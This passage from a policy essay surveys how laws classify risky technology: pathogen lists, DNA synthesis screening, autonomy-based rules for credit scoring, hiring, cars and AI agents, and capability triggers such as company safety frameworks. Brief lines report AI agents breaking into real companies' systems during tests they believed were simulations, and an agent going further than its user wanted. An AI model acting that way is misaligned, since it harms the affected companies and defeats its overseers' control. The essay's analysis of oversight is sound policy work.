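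This kind of over-inclusion can also reduce security. An unnecessary report on a harmless AI model wastes some time, but controls on anthrax research often affect the people who develop vaccines and treatments for it. *Pathogen Security* cites a warning by Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that the controls might hinder work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable to biological attack.

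### Adding and removing names

The regular reviews let officials remove agents that no longer justify this burden. In December 2024 they removed five, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. Three were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock. The others were African horse sickness virus and an organism that causes a disease of maize. APHIS, the USDA agency for animal and plant health, acknowledged that the controls had restricted research into treatments and countermeasures, and expected more laboratories to take it up.

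The same review moved Nipah virus into Tier 1. HHS had also proposed taking the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin out of Tier 1, but dropped the idea after a period of public comment. It left other proposed changes to the regulations for a separate rule, as the CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) notes. (The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or CDC, runs HHS's part of the programme.)

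The changes took effect on January 16, 2025, more than four years after the departments published their first notice about them in 2020. The review could take this long without breaking its two-year schedule because officials count the two years from the end of one review to the start of the next. In the Federal Register (2024), USDA wrote that it had begun the review within two years of completing the previous one.

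Additions can be slow too. The SARS coronavirus caused an international outbreak in 2003 but was not added to the list until October 2012. When the CDC thinks a danger is urgent, however, it can act in a day. On November 17, 2021, the CDC (2021) added hybrids of the SARS virus and SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes covid, and the rule took effect on publication. Laboratories subject to the rules also needed the CDC's approval before making such a hybrid. The Federal Select Agent Program (2022) told laboratories that the CDC had used the same emergency procedure for the 1918 influenza virus and for a relative of anthrax. The public could comment on the 2021 rule only after it was in force, and the CDC published its response in March 2023, 16 months after the rule took effect.

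The covid virus itself was not on the list, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. By 2021 it was in hospitals and testing laboratories all over the world, so controlling possession would have caused enormous trouble and kept it from almost nobody. The new entry covered only versions of the virus deliberately given features that made SARS dangerous. An ordinary list of species had no place for such an organism, so the CDC had in effect added a description of a dangerous modification to a list of names.

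### Why names fit synthetic DNA badly

The CDC could write that entry because it already knew which combination worried it. DNA synthesis, which lets people order genetic material to their specification, causes a more general problem. In 2002 three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without starting from a live virus. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, said the work was meant as a warning. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, point out that the result changed the policy debate, although it was not surprising because researchers had laid its foundations two decades earlier. The select-agent rules had concentrated on cultures, which a person would have to get from a laboratory or from nature, but the danger could now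 also begin with an order for DNA.

The select-agent list is organized by organism, but the danger of a DNA sequence depends on what it does. An order for DNA doesn't come with a reliable species name, and even a match with a listed species may not indicate danger, because much of a dangerous microbe's genome does the same routine work as the genomes of its harmless relatives. An engineered microbe might still belong to a harmless species after someone has given it a dangerous property. The regulations do cover some genetic material, including the complete genomes of certain viruses and DNA that codes for working toxins, but these entries are also based on the listed agents.

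Defining an organism by its sequence also causes problems. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to make or acquire smallpox virus without permission, and defined the virus to include any derivative containing more than 85% of its gene sequence. Read literally, that definition might include vaccinia, the much milder virus used in smallpox vaccine. DNA manufacturers worried that they could help someone commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order. In 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, recommended repealing the provision. It also wanted experts to explore regulating by function instead of by list, although it found that scientists did not agree on how to define the sequences associated with select agents.

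The National Institutes of Health then asked the National Research Council what scientific advances would allow officials to replace a "relatively static list" with predictions from DNA. Such a system would let regulators determine from an unfamiliar organism's genome whether it belonged under select-agent controls. The council's report, *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), concluded that this was not feasible. A microbe's ability to cause disease depends on interactions among many genes and on the host it infects, and biologists could not predict that ability from a sequence accurately enough to base legal duties on the prediction.

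The council instead proposed using sequences to decide whether an organism counts as one of the agents already on the list. This is less ambitious than prediction, and easier, because it only involves comparing a new sequence with known examples. It would help a laboratory with an unusual strain, or a company with an order for a modified genome, to tell whether the rules applied. But people would still have to choose which agents to list, and the rules would not cover a dangerous organism unlike any of them.

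The council suggested a "yellow flag" system for genetic material that looked worrying but did not amount to a select agent. A flag would prompt someone to ask questions about the order without subjecting the customer to all the select-agent controls. False alarms would therefore do less harm, so the system could cover more than the list does. The council made its judgement about prediction in 2010, well before AI models could design new proteins, but the distinction between recognising a known danger and predicting a new one still matters.

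On July 28, 2026, the White House released a policy on funding for high-risk biological research. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that it replaces frameworks built around a limited list of pathogens with an assessment of what the research could lead to. The policy appears to cover every pathogen, and it bans federal funding for seven kinds of work, including experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily. The select-agent list remains in effect because a funding policy can't repeal the 2002 statute.

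A policy like this can cover an organism that nobody has thought to list, but scientists can no longer look up a name to find out whether it applies to them. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording would make the rules more confusing. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, thought the policy could be either too permissive or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expected it to discourage all research on infectious disease. Forty projects the government had suspended in 2025 remained on hold, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

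### Screening orders for DNA

DNA synthesis companies are well placed to notice a dangerous order because they see both the sequence and the customer. Some began screening voluntarily in the early 2000s by comparing orders with the genomes of select agents. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company and had a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. Many companies at the time screened their orders only sometimes or not at all.

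In 2009 DNA synthesis companies disagreed about how far to rely on a list when screening orders. One group wanted human experts to look at the closest match for each order in a public database of all known DNA. Two large manufacturers proposed an automatic check against a list of worrying sequences that they would keep up to date. This was faster and cheaper, but critics thought it less thorough, and its supporters withdrew it within about two months. Companies still had to pay for human checking, and as DNA became cheaper, each order brought in less money to cover an expert's time.

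HHS issued its first screening guidance in 2010. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, no other national government had published any. HHS advised companies to check their customers and to compare orders with the select-agent list and a similar list for export controls. An official working group had preferred voluntary guidance to legislation partly because guidance would be easier to update as the science progressed, but HHS took 13 years to revise it. By then the guidance was out of date because it concentrated on whole genomes of listed agents, while synthesis technology and knowledge of dangerous sequences had both advanced.

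The next change came through an AI policy, Executive Order 14110, which also created the 10²⁶ reporting threshold for AI models. The order called for stronger screening of nucleic acid synthesis because officials feared that AI would make biological design easier. In response, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024. Federally funded life-science researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that declared they followed the framework. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes plans to consider updates every two years and to widen the definition of "sequences of concern" by October 13, 2026.

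President Trump interrupted that schedule in May 2025 by ordering the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later there was no public sign of a new version, and the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to ask whether one existed. The White House released the new version on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline and after the date for the wider definition had also passed.

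In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that screening programs could miss some proteins of concern after AI had redesigned them, and that a software update improved detection. In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) found that two of four updated programs exceeded the federal framework's requirements and that further upgrades improved the other two, but still called for new approaches. Developers did not have to wait for a new federal policy to make these improvements, but a policy could require every supplier to use software that has them.

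The November 2026 policy partly achieves that. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the government will no longer rely mainly on suppliers' own declarations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards, will verify the screening services. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, adds that NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. NIST can therefore revise the list as it learns more, without rewriting the duties that depend on it.

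Compared with the 2024 framework, the main differences are these:

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same |
| Evidence of screening | Mainly the supplier's own declaration | A screening service that NIST has verified |
| Benchtop machines | Rules for their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
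| Planned review | Every two years, or as appropriate | At least every four years |

The new policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who violates it can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can also count against their whole institution. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. But Endy was unsure that NIST would get the money to do so much work in so little time. The policy makes the agency's duties depend on available funding.

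The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals unless they take federal money for life-science research. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hoped that suppliers would screen every customer anyway, since many serve both federally funded and private customers. NTI is less optimistic about suppliers that have only private customers, because they would bear the cost of screening and get little in return. The gap exists because the government imposed the policy through conditions on federal funding. A president can attach such conditions to grants without Congress, but has no similar power over people who don't receive any.

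Gronvall objects that screening covers only one source of danger. Researchers can alter existing organisms without ordering a synthetic genome, and an American policy does not apply abroad. Gronvall considers screening necessary but would also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against both natural and deliberate epidemics, even if no one had listed the organism beforehand.

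A law covering every customer has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter calling for one, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. NTI wants lawmakers to combine the bills pending in both houses of Congress into a law that applies to all suppliers, requires a review of the rules every two years, and authorizes NIST to test screening services against sequences designed by AI. A statute would also be harder for a new president to undo than the 2024 framework, which President Trump ordered replaced when it was only a year old.

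## Categories based on autonomy

Some laws classify a system by how much it does without a person, whatever its size or design. "Autonomy" in such laws can mean three things. A decision can be automatic, as when software refuses a loan application that no employee reads. A machine can operate with nobody at the controls, like a driverless taxi. And an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by doing things such as running code or sending emails, can take many actions in a row without anyone's approval. A system can have one of these kinds of autonomy without the others. A loan program, for example, may decide without an employee but stop after that one decision. A coding agent may take 300 actions and still lack the third kind of autonomy because its user approves each one.

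The rules share a threat model in which a machine makes a harmful mistake and nobody can notice or correct it. They use the absence of a person as a proxy for that danger, on the assumption that a human in the loop removes most of it. But if people mostly accept what the machine proposes, a company can escape the rules by adding a person to the process without making anyone safer.

### A score that banks rely on

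Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law allows it or the person explicitly agrees. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the result.

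The word "solely" lets a bank avoid the rule by having an employee look at the computer's recommendation before refusing the loan. European privacy regulators advised that a token gesture isn't enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, but a rejected applicant can't see how carefully anyone read the file.

In the leading case, a lender in Germany turned down an applicant, known in court as OQ, after getting a poor credit score from the agency SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The lender made the decision but didn't know how the score worked, so neither company could be made to explain it.

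In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union closed that gap in *OQ v Land Hessen*. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first interpretation of Article 22. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign or end a contract. The duties therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, it applies even if nobody invokes it.

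The court was repairing a gap that had existed from the start rather than one created by new technology. Lenders were using credit scores long before the GDPR, and the drafters knew that people defer to computers. In 1992, when the European Commission was revising its proposal for the GDPR's predecessor, it warned that a computer's output can seem so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight. The legislators still wrote "solely", perhaps as a compromise with businesses that used computers to assist their staff. AI has made the gap matter more by putting scores and recommendations into many more decisions.

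The repair makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how its customers behave, which it can't easily observe. The same score can be an automated decision when one bank almost always follows it and mere information when another bank treats it as one factor among several. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act also allows many more such decisions, provided that people can challenge them.

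### Employers who judge themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly audit for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. The law covers only tools that "substantially" assist or replace an employer's own judgement. The city's rules narrowed this to three cases: the tool's output is the only factor, it counts for more than any other factor, or it overrides a conclusion people reached another way. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* advises that employers can properly consider themselves exempt as long as human managers play the predominant role.

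A factor's official weight is a poor measure of its influence. Suppose an employer ranks applicants on a 100-point scale, where a tool's score counts for 30% and ratings from a recruiter and a manager count for 35% each. The tool's scores range from 20 to 95, but the recruiter and manager give nearly everyone between 60 and 70. An applicant who gets 95 from the tool and 60 from both people totals 70.5 points, while one who gets 20 from the tool and 70 from both people totals 55. The tool largely decides the ranking, but the law doesn't apply because the tool has the smallest weight.

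For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The missing documents don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used tools the law covers, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside its definition. An outsider can't tell these employers from ones that ignored the law, which is the problem the title refers to.

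Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, and American employment lawyers treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a strong reason to conclude that its managers made the decisions and that it did not have to publish the audit.

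In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, as AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics* reports. Much of the failure was therefore ordinary weak enforcement, which the city has promised to improve. Better inspectors would still have to find out how much a hiring manager relied on a score, which the manager may not know.

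The definition is also becoming outdated. It describes tools that produce a "simplified output" such as a score, classification or recommendation. A language model can instead write a paragraph about each applicant, praising one and sounding lukewarm about another. It isn't clear whether the definition covers such a summary, though it could sway a manager just as much as a number.

### Driverless cars and supervised ones

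Rules for cars use the engineering society SAE's scale, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must always watch the road. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, and the person must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car, such as a Waymo taxi, needs no driver within a defined area and set of conditions.

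California's rules for autonomous vehicles start at level 3, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) tightened them in April 2026. Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that a company must test first with a driver in the vehicle, then without one, and only then offer a commercial driverless service. Before that last step, a light vehicle must complete at least 100,000 test miles and a heavy one at least a million. The company needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, even a change to its days of operation. A carmaker needs no such permit for a level 2 system, because the law regards the human as the driver.

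A car's automation level depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do, including what the company expects of the driver. A level 2 system can therefore improve until it drives for weeks without a mistake and still be level 2, as long as the company tells drivers to supervise it. Supervision gets harder as the system improves, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies" of automation. She observed that people get less practice when the machine they monitor is more reliable, and that they are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens.

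Federal investigators found evidence that drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, weren't always watching the road, even though they were formally in charge. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to play a part. These figures don't show whether Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving, because they leave out the miles people drove safely with it.

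NHTSA had already put both classes, level 2 and level 3 and above, under one crash-reporting order in 2021. The order counts a system as involved if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, even if it handed control back just before impact. But companies had to report far more of the minor crashes of cars at level 3 and above. In June 2025 NHTSA eased the order further for level 2 cars, and manufacturers no longer had to report a crash only because the car was towed away. Many carmakers also can't tell remotely whether a driver had the system on. Regulators therefore know most about cars at level 3 and above, which are the smaller class.

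The stricter class allowed California's DMV to bar Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026. Three Waymo taxis had driven into a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The restriction applied to both Waymo's commercial and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, although the order didn't require it, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

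Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents and that its cars hit nothing. The DMV could still act because one company was responsible for every car and needed a DMV permit to operate. If three drivers using level 2 systems had entered the same closure, the police could have ticketed each of them, but the DMV would have had no permit to restrict.

The class with stricter rules is not clearly the more dangerous one. In an analysis that Fortune reported in November, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. The figure is the company's own and is weak evidence about freeways, where its cars have driven less. Close regulation may also be part of why the cars are safe. Still, a state that wanted to prevent the most injuries would probably scrutinize level 2 systems more closely than California does.

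### Three hundred approvals

Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed a similar scale for AI agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels describe the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
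| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only for permission in specified risky situations |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can only monitor it |

They distinguish autonomy from capability and from what they call agency, both of which people often confuse with it. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, so capability doesn't determine autonomy. Agency depends partly on the tools an agent can use. An agent that can only run a calculator may work all day unsupervised and do no harm, while one with access to email and a bank account could do a great deal of harm even if it checks in often. A rule based on autonomy alone would put the calculator agent in the stricter class.

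They suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the level at which an agent operates. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which helps companies sort their agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It cites the driving levels as a model of how such a scale can support regulation. The agent levels share the main weakness of the driving levels, which is that they classify a system by its intended supervision.

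If a coding agent asks its user before running each command, and a task takes 300 commands, checking them at 30 seconds each takes two and a half hours, which may be longer than doing the job by hand. Nearly all the requests are harmless, so the user learns that clicking "yes" is almost always right. The user is still classed as an approver, despite barely acting as an observer. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and list how to prevent meaningless approvals as an open question.

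Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests probably deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove that people weren't reading them. It was still one of the company's reasons for letting a second AI model approve routine actions instead. In a small test on real cases where the agent had gone further than its user wanted, the second model missed 17%. The test didn't measure how many a tired person would have missed.

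Asking for approval less often is probably the better design. If ten of the 300 commands delete data or reach outside systems, a user can read those ten carefully in five minutes. Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents, from January 2026, recommends this approach, with human approval at significant points such as before irreversible actions. The user then depends on the software to flag the right ten. This is a serious weakness, because agents have broken into real companies' systems during tests they had been told were simulations.

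Lawmakers who want to use a scale would also have to choose one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions, lists several that don't match. On one, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and acts only when a person calls on it. Feng and colleagues use the same word at level 3 for the user, whom a mostly independent agent asks for advice. The review also finds that people may come to rely too much on an AI with hardly any autonomy.

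### How much a human reviewer helps

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by computers, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that all of them assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence didn't support, because people are generally poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Worse, the promise of oversight can make an agency comfortable adopting a faulty tool, and the official who signs off can then be blamed for it.

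Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan state computer system accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment-benefit fraud. When the state reviewed the cases, it found that 85% of the 40,195 accusations the system had made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had some involvement. The law's distinction between the two therefore matched a real difference in error rates, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Even with staff involved, the process was hardly safe, since nearly half the accusations were wrong.

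Expertise gives only limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and less than 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The researchers had planted more errors than a good system would make, so the radiologists probably trusted the suggestions more than they deserved, but people also trust a usually reliable system too much in the cases where it fails.

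The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them tended to improve results when people outperformed the AI and to worsen results when the AI outperformed people.

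This explains how a category based on human involvement can go out of date without anyone trying to evade it. A reviewer adds accuracy by knowing or noticing something the machine doesn't, and has fewer chances to do so as the machine improves. But the experiments mostly involved single, ordinary judgements, so they are weak evidence of whether a person would stop an agent about to do something disastrous, where catching one error in a thousand could justify a lot of wasted attention.

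### Someone to answer for it

A better reason to keep these categories is that they make somebody answerable. Someone refused a loan by a computer needs to know whom to ask, what information counted and how to get a mistake corrected, even if the computer is more accurate than a bank clerk. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a cheap contract because of an automated credit check. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of which personal data had been used to produce the result and how. That right applies because the GDPR treats automated decisions as a separate class.

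Rights like this work only if people can find and use them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* on the New York hiring law concluded that job seekers couldn't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. An employer can publish everything the law requires and still leave a rejected applicant no better informed.

Naming a responsible person can also protect the company that built the system. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona, while the car's safety driver was looking away. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of role a "moral crumple zone", because the human absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. California's permits avoid this by making the company answerable for a driverless car.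 The SCHUFA ruling similarly makes the agency that calculates a credit score answerable for it.

It makes sense to keep the categories for accountability but attach the duties to whoever designs and profits from the system. A duty to explain a decision or hear an appeal is worth having whether or not an employee approved the decision. The employee's presence is a much weaker basis for separating dangerous systems from safe ones, and a law that exempts every supervised system gives companies a reason to hire inattentive supervisors.

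### Traits instead of supervision

Two recent bills in Congress focus on what a system could do alone, whether or not anyone is watching it. A 2025 Senate bill, summarised in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, would have the government assess systems that can operate autonomously for long periods or might modify themselves to escape human control. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes prison terms of up to 20 years for violations.

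The bill would ban superintelligence and any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these traits include the capacity to modify its own functions, deceive humans or help design weapons of mass destruction. Only self-modification resembles autonomy in the other laws' sense, and even that trait is judged by what the system can do, so a developer couldn't avoid the ban by adding an approval step.

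The drawback is that the category is very broad. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article opposing the bill in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, points out that the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research is enough by itself to put a model in the category. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI. If so, the bill would ban models that companies now sell. This may be what the sponsors want, since they also propose to pause advanced AI development, but it makes "precursor" a poor description of a class that includes current products. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. The September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

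## Capability triggers

A capability trigger makes a duty depend on what a model can do in tests, regardless of how the developer trained the model or who supervises it. The "precursor" traits in the Sanders and Casar bill are a loose version of this. Training compute is a crude proxy because it relies on a chain of correlations, and testing abilities directly removes most of that chain.

### From a harm to a pass mark

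METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy from a non-profit that tests AI models, includes a trigger for cyberattacks. It has five parts:

1. **Harm.** Attackers damage critical infrastructure, steal data on a large scale or disrupt many systems at once.
2. **Ability.** A model can carry out such attacks by itself, for no more than it would cost to hire human experts.
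3. **Test.** The developer gives the model hacking challenges, graded by how long a typical human expert needs for them.
4. **Pass mark.** The model solves eight-hour challenges with 50% reliability.
5. **Duty.** Before developing such a model, the company must protect its weights against theft by most attackers. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking abilities.

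METR offered this as an illustration and warned that the duties might not be enough.

The pass mark involves the most guesswork. Price matters because a model changes the threat most when it is cheaper than a hired hacker. A model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, so if each attempt costs c, a success costs c/p. If an attempt costs $100 and an expert charges $800 for the eight hours, the model is cheaper whenever p is above 100/800, or 12.5%, which is far below 50%. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the break-even rate falls to 1.25%. Attackers may still prefer a reliable model, because failed attempts can alert the target. But falling prices can make a fixed pass mark out of date even if no model improves.

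The developer also has to decide when to test. In METR's example, the developer runs quick tests each time effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) doubles and before giving the model new tools. It runs the full set of tests before release and, with some exceptions, every six months for its most capable models on the market.

### Who sets the standard

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Because the standard is relative, it rises as models improve and nobody has to revise it, but ranking a model against its rivals doesn't show what harm it could do. The EU addresses this in its Code of Practice, under which developers who sign set risk tiers for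 four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. At least one tier has to be beyond what their models can already do.

California lets companies choose their own thresholds. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and follow it or risk a fine. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law built on existing practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published safety policies.

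But SB 53 doesn't necessarily bind a company to its best-known policy. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which applies the relevant parts of its internal policy, the Preparedness Framework. Both companies' internal policies remain voluntary.

Under President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, the federal government chooses the test and the pass mark and keeps them classified. The test covers only hacking, probably because of an Anthropic announcement two months earlier.

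### The Mythos release

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. On the same day, it gave its staff access to an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model seemed so capable that Anthropic had first spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage internal systems, a check the company had never done before.

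Anthropic's policy never had a formal threshold for hacking, though earlier versions listed cyber operations as under "active assessment". Williams and Freund, who write for the research group GovAI, note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 3.0 dropped this listing. Anthropic gave no reason in the new policy, but they suggest it may have come to think that hacking was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

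In tests, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On April 7, six weeks after its staff began using the model, Anthropic announced that there would be no general release. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity. Attackers and defenders can both use this skill, so the limited release gave defenders time to find and fix flaws first.

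Anthropic withheld the model because of a danger for which its Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold. In a footnote to its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, the company wrote that the decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. The policy had four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by the model and one for automated research. Anthropic assessed the model against all four and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

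OpenAI and Google DeepMind did have thresholds for hacking. On the day of the announcement, the three companies' main safety policies covered these dangers:

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion or manipulation | No | Dropped in 2025 | Added in 2025 |
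| Sabotage or loss of control | Yes | Under research only | Exploratory |

Part of the explanation is how Anthropic defines a catastrophe. In the Responsible Scaling Policy, the word means something like a threat to human survival or to the stability of global systems. In the compliance framework, it includes more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. A large cyberattack could easily meet the compliance framework's definition and fall far short of the Responsible Scaling Policy's. The compliance framework does cover hacking, with tiers for what a model can do, but Anthropic's account of the release decision relies on the test results and cites no threshold from either document.

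Anthropic acted cautiously without a threshold, but nothing in its policy obliged it to. A company with more to lose from a delay could have adopted the same policy and sold the same model without breaking any of its promises. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records three more revisions by July 2026, none of which added a threshold for hacking. Anthropic has kept restricting access without one, and it offered a later model, Mythos 5.1, directly only to people and organisations it had vetted.

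### A secret test for hacking

For more than a year after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, his administration mostly tried to remove constraints on AI developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the June 2026 order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing advanced models before release. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a reduced version on June 2, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement.

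The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* requires agencies to set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. They must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. Much of the order resembles Anthropic's programme for defenders, but it doesn't mention Mythos, so the connection is an inference.

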